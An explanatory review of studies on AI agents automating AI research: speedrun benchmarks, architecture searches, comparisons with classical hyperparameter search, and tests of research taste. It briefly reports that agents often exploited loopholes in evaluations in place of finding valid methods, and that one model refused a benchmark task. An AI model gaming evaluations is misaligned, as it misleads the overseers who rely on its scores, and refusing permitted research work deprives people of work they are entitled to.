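The noise estimate in the agents' instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs it also discovered that repeating a training run with the same seed changes the loss a little, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the instructions. Same-seed variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows this can compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller differences without extra training runs.

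Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or took a crash as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique, row normalisation, because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated a borderline result on three seeds and did eight runs only when the gain looked real.

They also retested old decisions after changing other parts of the recipe. Opus 5 set a new best after revisiting β₂, a setting that controls how quickly an optimizer forgets past gradients. Kimi K3 removed two components that had helped it reach its previous best, because a new form of normalisation had made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful alone but useful together. Karpathy's loop would have missed such pairs. One of Fable 5's late retests saved 31 steps.

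Some agents built small simulations to find out why an experiment had failed. When Kimi K3 first tried SOAP, the loss was 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. Kimi K3 wrote a toy problem and found that SOAP's updates were almost perpendicular to the gradient. After it fixed the code, the loss fell to 3.57. Kimi K3 then rejected SOAP on better evidence than the first run had provided.

In another case, Kimi K3 tried to improve the polynomial that Muon uses. It found coefficients that brought a matrix's singular values to between 0.9991 and 1.0009 in precise arithmetic, much closer to 1 than the usual coefficients do. But the loss in training rose slightly, from 3.28684 to 3.28895, so Kimi K3 dropped the idea. The idea was sensible, and a person could easily have proposed it. Jordan and his collaborators had already found that the rougher approximation worked well enough.

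An agent must experiment carefully to recognise a new method, though careful experiments alone will not produce one. If it gives up on ideas because of bugs in its own code, it will reject good new ideas as well as bad ones.

### Why the scores are not comparable

The studies measured different things from different starting points, so their results don't show that agents went from recovering less than 10% of human progress in May to 82% in August.

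| Study | Starting point | Measure of progress | Resources | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May | Public baseline, then other contestants' latest work | Training steps, against a human record of 2,990 | Two agents, 14,000 GPU-hours, internet access and about 100 interventions | 2,930 steps |
| NanoGPT-Bench | An earlier state of the contest | Share of five months of human progress | Eight H100s for 2.7 days, no internet | Less than 10% |
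| METR | Record 78 | Training time saved, against the cost of human work | Up to $10,000 and five days per agent | About 1.5% |
| Prime Intellect, August | Tuned baseline of 3,290 steps | Share of the gap to a human record of 2,600 | Eight H200s per run, up to 8.7 days, no internet | 81.7% |

The most important difference is the starting point. METR's agents started from a script that people, and a few agents, had already improved 77 times. In Prime Intellect's August study, the agents started from a tuned baseline that lacked the methods that had since lowered the human record by 690 steps, so more easy improvements remained. A 1% gain on METR's test may have been harder to find than a 10% gain on Prime Intellect's.

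The human record also fell, from 2,990 steps in May to 2,600 in August. Fable 5's 2,726 steps would have beaten the May record by 264. Measured against that record, Fable 5 would have closed 188% of the gap (564 / 300), ignoring small differences in how the two studies checked results. Only the May agents could claim a record, even though Fable 5 went further with less help in August.

Results in seconds can't be compared with results in steps, because the optimizer track does not penalise slow steps. AI companies also have their own variants. According to Prime Intellect, in OpenAI's test a model works on the main track with one H100 for less than a day, while in Anthropic's it has to optimise a small model on CPUs.

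Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. METR and Prime Intellect each found that newer models did much better than older ones under the same conditions, though luck may explain some of the difference.

### Results since September 2026

METR now uses a constrained version of the contest, called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to assess Anthropic's models before release. In early September, METR (2026) used it to supplement other evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1, such as benchmark scores and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. Three weeks later, METR (2026) included it among five tasks used to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI R&D.

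The task mattered more in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In November, METR (2026) judged the model to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and what Anthropic had reported about it. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

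A strong score on the speedrun may overstate a model's general research ability if its developer trained it on the speedrun. METR noted in July that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it had done this. Developers have more reason to train models on the speedrun as it becomes a more popular test, even if they don't intend to inflate the scores.

The main-track record has fallen much faster than METR's estimates of steady progress would suggest. One entry cut it from 67.56 seconds to 39.9 by combining a new optimizer, less precise arithmetic and several other changes. In October 2026, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, by far the largest single improvement in the contest's history.

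Brunborg's method takes advantage of repetition in web text. A lookup table can record a quotation that appears only once or twice, which is too rarely for a small model to memorise it. While the GPUs train the model, the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table lists which tokens tend to follow each n-gram (sequence of tokens). The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

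The validation text includes a passage from *The Merchant of Venice*, for example. On this and several other passages that appear no more than five times in the table's source text, the model's loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. The hints typically raise the probability the model gives the correct next token from 3% or less to more than 80%. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary repeated text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

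This one step made training 5.95 times as fast. On the logarithmic scale, it accounts for

ln(39.9 / 6.7) / ln(2,700 / 6.7) ≈ 1.78 / 6.0 ≈ 30%

of all the progress since the original 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. Counting n-grams is one of the oldest techniques in language modelling, so METR might well call the idea adapted, though the use of it was far from obvious. If METR called it invented, invention's share of the total would be far above 14%.

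At METR's rate of $2,500 for each 1%, an improvement of this size would have cost about $440,000 in human work. METR had warned that the rate might not hold over a wider range, and it now seems to be a poor predictor of the gain from a single good idea. Prime Intellect's agents could not have found this idea because the optimizer track does not allow changes to the model or the data. METR's agents worked on the main track, where they mostly adjusted settings, but the human contestants had also overlooked the idea for more than two years.

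## Open-ended searches for new model designs

The speedrun rewards tuning, so it is a limited test of originality. Other researchers have set more open-ended problems, in which an agent must find a better method and may redesign the model.

### Published problems with the solution removed

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five tasks from papers that leading conferences highlighted in 2025. Each task kept the paper's data, evaluation code and baseline methods but removed its proposed method. The agent had to beat the baselines with its own method. It could search only web pages from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

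An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best baseline in 1 of 15 runs. In that run, the task was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction, and the agent also beat the published method overall. However, the task has two versions of its main metric, and the agent won on only one. It scored 0.589 against the paper's 0.463 on one version, and 0.525 against 0.602 on the other. The average ratio is

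(0.589 / 0.463 + 0.525 / 0.602) / 2 ≈ (1.27 + 0.87) / 2 = 1.07,

so a 7% lead combines a 27% win with a 13% loss.

The researchers also gave agents a short description of the missing idea, but the agents still did not beat the baselines. In a reinforcement-learning task, the agent correctly planned to train on artificial experience produced by a second model, but the second model never produced any. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that difficulty carrying out ideas held these agents back more than difficulty finding them.

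The agents also proposed similar ideas under different names. One task was to teach an image model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent proposed adding small trainable matrices to the model and penalising changes to weights that had mattered for earlier categories. They called this SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the agents often got the idea from the baseline code and then kept refining it.

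These agents used models from 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 has since succeeded in more than half the cases in the similar Berkeley test, which suggests agents have improved a lot, although the tasks differ.

### Ten weeks on one vision transformer

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent a single problem and let it work for ten weeks. The agent tried about 100 changes and used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

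A vision transformer usually divides an image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them. It represents each patch as a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. In this project, attention could operate only between channels, and the model had to combine neighbouring parts of the image with convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this design because standard recipes do not apply to it. The agent had probably been trained on far more text about ordinary attention, so some of its default choices would be wrong.

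The agent changed one thing at a time, recorded its reasons in a log, trained the model and kept the change only if accuracy rose, much as in Karpathy's autoresearch. It started on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, and moved on to harder datasets when the researchers told it to.

| Stage | Changes tried | Changes kept | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, early gains | 6 | 4 | 69.67% to 92.52% |
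| CIFAR-10, training settings and layout | 7 | 5 | 92.52% to 94.11% |
| CIFAR-10, plateau | 29 | 6 | 94.11% to 95.10% |
| CIFAR-10, with access to papers | 21 | 8 | 95.10% to 96.59% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 32 | About a third | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 18 | 2 | 77.65% to 77.91% |

The agent's first idea was to add a feedforward network, a block that processes the result of each attention step. It raised accuracy by 21.41 points, which is

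21.41 / 26.92 ≈ 79.5%

of the whole gain on CIFAR-10. Almost every transformer has feedforward networks, and the log classes the change as a new value for an existing setting. About 80% of the gain therefore came from switching on a standard part that the starting model lacked. This says more about the weakness of the starting model than about the agent's originality.

Some of the later gains may not be real. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the 0.01-point gain from the last change the agent kept during the plateau amounted to one more correctly classified image. The researchers did not repeat every accepted experiment with other random seeds.

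The recovery began when the researchers gave the agent access to papers and public code. They also told it that it could change the code and had to cite a source for each idea or say the idea was its own. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the agent kept 38% of its changes, up from 21% during the plateau. The researchers did all this at once, so nobody can tell how much the papers helped. The successful changes were small, averaging 0.19 points.

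#### What the agent rediscovered, overturned and missed

The agent rediscovered several known results by experiment, such as that a deeper model beats a wider one of the same size. Transformers usually split attention into several "heads" that work in parallel, each on part of the data. The agent tried this twice, lost 1.13 and 0.36 points, and rejected it, concluding that each head had too little information to compare channels properly. Safdar and Saadeldin count this as a rediscovery too, because they believe earlier work on channel attention had reached the same conclusion.

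The agent ignored several research directions listed in its instructions, including training the model to imitate a larger one. It tended to stay close to whatever had worked last. On ImageNet, its best change adapted Linformer, a published method for making attention more efficient, and added 0.26 points. It then tried five variations on that change, and all of them failed. Its notes included an instruction to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation.

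Some of the agent's conclusions did not carry over to harder problems. Turning off Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 points, but on CIFAR-100, turning it back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent kept its old settings for the new problem and reconsidered them only after a person told it to.

### Nine goals for one small language model

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, gave agents more kinds of progress to aim for. They took the small language model from Karpathy's autoresearch and replaced its single score with nine goals, such as using fewer weights, less training text or less memory. For goal j, an agent looks for a program p that solves

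minimise Targetⱼ(p), subject to L(p) < τ and Resourcesⱼ(p) < bⱼ,

where L is the validation loss, τ is the highest loss allowed and bⱼ is a set of limits on other resources. When the goal is to use as few weights as possible, this becomes

minimise N(p), subject to:

- validation loss below 1.05 bits per byte
- at most 239.1 million arithmetic operations per training token
- at most 44.0 GiB of training memory

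where N(p) is the number of weights. An agent can therefore keep a change that makes the model smaller but slightly worse, which Karpathy's loop would reject.

Chen and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in six harnesses each, allowing each search 100 experiments of up to ten minutes' training. The smallest model that met the requirements had 13.20 million weights, 74% fewer than the original 50.33 million. Opus 5 found it in GEAR, a harness that evolves a population of programs. GPT-6 Astra's best result was 15.28 million weights. These reductions are large partly because the starting program came from a project that aimed to minimise loss, not size.

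#### The 32 findings

Chen and colleagues catalogued 32 distinct findings from the searches, 20 of which the agents had accepted as improvements. Many resemble published work.

| Finding | How it works | Related published work |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | Passes data through one block of weights eight times, adjusting the strength of each pass | A 2026 method that sets the strength from the number of passes |
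| Shared attention memory | Lets several layers use the same stored data about earlier tokens | Cross-layer attention (2024) |
| Smaller optimizer memory | Keeps one average of squared gradients for each token's row of weights, instead of one for each weight | Adam-mini |
| Single vocabulary table | Uses one table of token vectors for three purposes | Sharing one table between input and output (2016) |

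In the looped transformer, pass number ℓ updates the model's internal state, h, in two steps:

u = h + αℓ · Attention(h), then h = u + βℓ · Feedforward(u).

The model uses the same attention and feedforward weights on every pass but learns separate strengths, αℓ and βℓ, for each pass. This version came from a search that allowed a loss of up to 2.0 bits per byte, so it does not explain how the agents reached 13.20 million weights at the stricter standard.

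The catalogue is much more varied than the changes Karpathy's agent made to nanochat. Models can evidently propose structural changes when the goal rewards them, so an agent can look less inventive than it is when it searches only for the lowest loss.

#### Combining the findings

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the findings could help make a better model. They gave an agent a library of ideas from the searches and let it train each new candidate for up to an hour. The best design had the same number of weights as the original program, but its loss was 0.9112 bits per byte instead of 0.9295, about 2% lower. When both used the same amount of computation for training, the new design's training loss was 2.8% lower.

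None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the original program, but 203 of 305 did over the whole search. Much of the gain came from sharing a table of token vectors and moving capacity between layers. The final change, splitting each feedforward network into two independent halves, sounds more original, but it lowered the loss only from 0.911221 to 0.911213, which is far too little to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues compared the result with the original program, not with an equally long search without the library, so we can't tell from this test how much the old ideas helped.

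They also retrained some of the winning ten-minute programs for an hour without changing them. One that GEAR had found stayed ahead of the original for about 51 minutes but finished behind it, with a loss of 0.9478. Its learning rate had dropped to the minimum after about 27 minutes. A short test can therefore find a useful design with settings that fail in longer training.

### Agents against classical search

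When Karpathy released autoresearch, critics asked whether an older search method would have done as well. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on his original task. One of the methods they tried was the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a form of Bayesian optimisation. TPE divides past experiments into good and bad ones and estimates how common each combination of settings, x, is in either group. If these estimates are l(x) for the good group and g(x) for the bad one, TPE next tries settings for which

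l(x) / g(x)

is high.

The researchers automatically extracted 14 settings from the training script and chose a range for each by hand. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the researchers ran each three times. The starting program scored about 0.991 bits per byte.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
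| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES, another classical method | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

TPE and Opus 4.6 effectively tied, since each one's results varied by about 0.002 or more between runs. On this task, the critics were right that a language model offered no advantage over classical search. The smaller model did worse than random choice when it could only pick settings. The models had no tools for looking up papers or analysing code, so a full coding agent might have done better.

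Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes every experiment, and for 30% of them the language model receives CMA-ES's calculations and may replace the proposal. In one case, Qwen changed a batch size from 133,143 to 131,072, a power of two, which suits the hardware better. CMA-ES can discover this only by trial. But when Qwen controlled 80% of the experiments, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone.

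TPE did much worse in *Auto-Research Arena*. Chen and colleagues compared seven methods, using Opus 5 for the agents, and TPE finished last.

| Goal | Starting program | TPE | Range for Opus 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 50.33 | 26.35 | 13.20–17.83 |
| Training tokens (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152–198 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 50–99 |

TPE could halve the number of weights by choosing smaller dimensions, but it could not make layers share weights because no setting allowed it. The agents in this study also ran a newer model than Opus 4.6, so both the newer model and the broader goals may have contributed to their advantage.

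### Why agents propose timid changes

Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of their agent's caution on their own rule, which keeps each improvement and undoes every other change. This form of search, called greedy hill-climbing, can miss a better design if reaching it requires a temporary drop in performance. Suppose the current design scores 95%, and a new one would score 94% at first but 96% after tuning. The rule discards the new design before anyone can tune it. Small changes to a good design are less likely to do serious damage, so they fill the record of successes, and an agent that learns from this record has good reason to propose more of them.

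Code changes jumped after the researchers altered the instructions but kept the same model, which supports their explanation. The agent was also more cautious than the rule required. After a bold idea failed, it proposed small changes for several turns, even when its instructions permitted another bold attempt. The researchers present the division between the two causes as a hypothesis because they ran only one agent under one set of rules.

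Other experiments suggest that the rule of starting from the best result so far is only part of the problem. Ferreira and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B choose settings without that rule, and it still moved only about a seventh as far between experiments as TPE did. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research codebases and four hours on each to improve the training method in any way they liked. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things such as running time or hyperparameters without changing how the model learned.

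In that study, submissions that made the bolder choice of changing how the model learned scored an average of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others, on a scale where 0.1 matches the existing method and 1 is a perfect result. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions making such changes rose from 8% to 64%. More reasoning may also have helped agents implement the changes correctly, so these figures do not show that bolder changes alone raised the scores.

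Keeping several designs does not always help either. In *Auto-Research Arena*, a simple harness that improved one program at a time came second with both models. Beam Search, which kept up to four programs, ranked well below it. Beam Search tried eight changes in each round before choosing which programs to keep, so it had only about 12 rounds to build on earlier results in 100 experiments. GEAR, which also keeps several programs, came first with GPT-6 Astra but fourth with Opus 5.

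Newer harnesses try to protect unproven ideas in other ways. In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a system that groups ideas by theme and reserves some experiments for neglected groups. It also checks whether the code implements the intended idea, and if an agent has tested something else, it records the result under the idea actually tested. This guards against the reversion to standard code that Karpathy noticed in 2025. The system beat its strongest competitor by 4.9 percentage points on long tasks in model development and GPU programming, and by 1.6 points on system optimisation tasks.

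Agents can also stop searching. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, describe a run on GPU code in which the last improvement came after 231 million tokens of a billion-token budget. The agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools at all. Restarting them did not help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The researchers' system starts every agent with a fresh context, has a separate agent assign experiments, and lets agents work on programs that perform worse than the best one so far. This system got the best final result on every task they tried. Removing either the fresh contexts or the assignments slowed progress, but those tests do not show how much working on the weaker programs helped.

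### A new attention design that worked at a larger size

One of the strongest results so far concerns linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size matrix, S. For each new token, the model produces a query, q, and retrieves information from S by computing Sq.

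*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of AI agents with different scientific backgrounds, private memories and shared evidence. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, an existing linear-attention design, and tested candidates of 150 million weights with equal training budgets. Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory in the form of a vector, c. In simplified form, the output for token t is

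outputₜ = Sₜqₜ + cₜ.

The matrix supplies information relevant to the query, and the vector adds context that does not depend on it. The design still beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of evaluation when scaled to 1.3 billion weights, nearly nine times the size at which the agents found it.

This is better evidence of a useful discovery than a gain on a small model alone. The choice of tests also mattered, because the improvements agents found when optimising only for text prediction carried over less consistently to other evaluations, such as information retrieval and common-sense reasoning.

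Both parts of the design have precedents, since recurrent networks passed a vector from one token to the next long before transformers existed. So whether the agents invented something depends on how obvious it was to combine them.

### Telling rediscovery from invention

A language model may have been trained on most published machine-learning research, so an idea that looks original may come from a paper that the evaluators have forgotten or never saw. Evaluators can prove that an idea is not new to the field by finding an earlier paper, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the idea is new.

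*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is one of the larger attempts to measure originality. The researchers examined 252 solutions that agents had produced for AI research tasks and, after manual review, classed only three (1.2%) as novel. Even those three used familiar components, though in a way that standard approaches would not suggest. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the evaluation than found a valid new approach. A reviewer who looks only for unusual solutions with high scores will therefore select many that exploit loopholes.

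METR reported a much higher share for the later speedrun records, but the two shares are not comparable because METR used a different definition and counted only ideas that had set records. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and have reviewers label the solutions without knowing who wrote them.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) takes a stronger view, concluding that its agents were only "sampling what training had placed in the weights". The agents followed the steps of the scientific method, predicting the result of each experiment and then comparing the prediction with the actual result. The conclusion is hard to test as a general claim because people's inventions, including Muon, also build on old ideas.

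The paper closest to the agents' looped transformer appeared in June 2026, probably too late to be in the training data of Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If so, and if the agents did not find the paper online, they worked out for themselves that each pass needed its own strength. They did not originate the underlying idea of reusing weights across layers, which the language model ALBERT had used in 2019.

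The other question is whether the agent learned the result from its experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tried splitting attention into several heads, which is the usual design, and found that it hurt performance. Its log shows that it rejected the design because of these experiments, not just its memory of other models. Such a log can show that an agent is able to learn something its training did not lead it to expect, though not that the result is new.

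## How well models choose ideas and experiments

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent showed some judgment when a bad result led it to go against its training. Such judgment is part of research taste, the ability that sceptics most often say AI lacks. Anthropic partly agrees. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

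Taste matters because experiments need scarce processors, and a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same hardware. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste, compares one part of it to choosing how to climb a mountain, where the choice of mountain corresponds to the choice of research problem.

### Experiments with a clear score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose an approach to a task. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them unpublished so that no model could train on them.

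They did publish one task they had not used. The model being tested must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the small model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A natural first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The model being tested then has to decide what to try next, such as repeating the Zulu text less or filtering out spam and cookie notices.

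The model only describes its experiments. A separate coding agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. Other models check that the descriptions don't leave research decisions to the coding agent and that its reports don't offer advice. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Using a separate coding agent does not seem to make models perform worse, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code.

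Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted, so a model was compared with the best of about three people.

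#### The compute multiplier

The main measure compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score, s:

compute multiplier = (expert's GPU-hours to reach s) / (model's GPU-hours to reach s).

Here s is the final score of whichever did worse, and that one's GPU-hours count as the full 40. If a model takes 17.4 hours to match an expert's final score, its multiplier is 40 / 17.4 ≈ 2.3. This was the average for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models. It means matching the best expert with

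1 / 2.3 ≈ 43%

of the compute. The saving is in time on one processor, and a company could not necessarily get the same benefit by running more experiments at once.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true figure could be anywhere from 87% to 23% of the expert's compute. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused, and a model's multiplier varies widely between tasks. Still, the whole interval is above 1, which is good evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the experts on tasks like these. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) also scored above 1, but their intervals extend below 1.

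The comparison with people is partly indirect. This measure doesn't count improvement beyond the experts' best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and converted the results to the human scale.

On average, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and an expert's run cost $9,123, most of it salary. A company could therefore pay for about 30 model runs for the price of one expert run.

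#### Why one measure doubles every 3 months and another every 14.6

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each model's final result was, however long it took:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score),

where the naive score comes from a deliberately simple solution.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
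| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier almost tripled while the performance multiplier rose by 13%.

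Efficiency doubles faster than the score because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on. Suppose a researcher's score grows with the fifth root of computing time. Doubling the researcher's efficiency then multiplies the final score by only 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15, and doubling the score requires 2⁵ = 32 times the efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 3 months, that takes 15 months, close to the observed 14.6.

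Real progress doesn't follow a fifth root exactly but tends to be fast at first and slow later, which may also explain part of the acceleration. An expert matched o1's final score with only about 7% of the compute, or just under 3 hours. Recent models reach scores at which each further gain takes an expert many hours, so the same improvement in the result now counts for more when measured in compute. The 3-month figure is relevant to how much compute better taste would save, but it doesn't mean that results are getting twice as good every 3 months.

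### Without a score, or a problem to start from

One objection is that these results only measure skill at optimising a metric, because someone else chose the problem and the score, as on the speedrun. Jaffe and Sherburn concede that they deliberately used tasks that are easy to check, and that they do not measure how well models choose problems, which is an important part of taste. They say that if models improve more slowly at choosing problems, forecasts based on their trend will predict progress that is too fast.

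They tested the effect of the metric by hiding it in four of the tasks. The models knew that a score existed, but not how it worked, and had no validation data. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the metric, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would do against people under equal conditions.

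Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 both built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5, the newer model, was better at designing a good measure of progress, which is a research skill.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the field, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% used a standard recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified a published method. With 40 GPU-hours on a well-defined task, experts and models may not need a new method or have enough compute to find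 one.

The experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, although the stronger agents on the speedrun had handled noise more carefully than the weaker ones.

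### Proposals that nobody has tested

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment in a setting with no score by comparing their preferences among AI safety proposals with those of experienced researchers. The work was done for Anthropic's fellowship programme and published in August.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help when a model's defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly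 confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and no other model clearly did better than guessing. If a model guesses on 92 pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points,

so even Fable 5 was only about two standard errors above chance.

Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77%, though no one took the test. For each proposal, they randomly picked one of the two scores from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who set the answer. They then checked how often the higher-scoring proposal in each pair matched the answer. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

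In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments but the models could not. One author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

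Some of the gap comes from models' tendency to favour the more direct answer when both proposals address the same question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it did so in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Training a model to follow instructions may teach it to judge a proposal by how well it answers the question rather than by whether the work is worth doing, as a researcher would.

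#### How both tests can be right

Both tests included Opus 5, which was about level with the best experts at choosing experiments but near chance at predicting researchers' preferences. The difference between the two tests' results is therefore not simply due to one group testing better models.

Feedback explains much of the difference between Opus 5's results in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks and in the proposal test. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, it proposed about 22 experiments per run and saw a score after each, so it could recover from a bad idea within hours. In the proposal test, it made one judgment and never learned the result. The author who replied on LessWrong is uncertain how well taste carries over from settings where results are easy to verify to those where they are hard to verify. Opus 5's multiplier dropped when the metric was hidden, which suggests that some taste fails to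 carry over even when the tasks are otherwise similar.

The tests also use different standards of correctness. In the first, a model can beat an expert by getting a better result. The second measures only whether the model agrees with expert researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed may sometimes have been right.

### When people carried out the ideas

Experts can be poor at predicting how an untested idea will turn out. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, language processing researchers rated research ideas without knowing who wrote them. They judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human experts.

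The group then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, and each spent more than 100 hours on the work. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the results. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the model's early advantage disappeared. Experts had overrated the model's ideas before anyone tried them.

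That study used a 2024 model, so its result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability, but it is still a good reason not to judge an AI's ideas by how they read. More recent studies use measured results instead of reviewers and test whether models can predict those results, although they do not compare the models' ideas with human ones.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

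A researcher who can predict that an experiment will fail can skip it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether models can make such predictions, using eight machine-learning competitions. Models first proposed changes to a working program, made them and recorded the new score. For example, Fable 5.1 added a second model to a program that identifies authors and averaged the two models' predictions, which lowered the loss from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then predicted the effect of each change from its description and the code.

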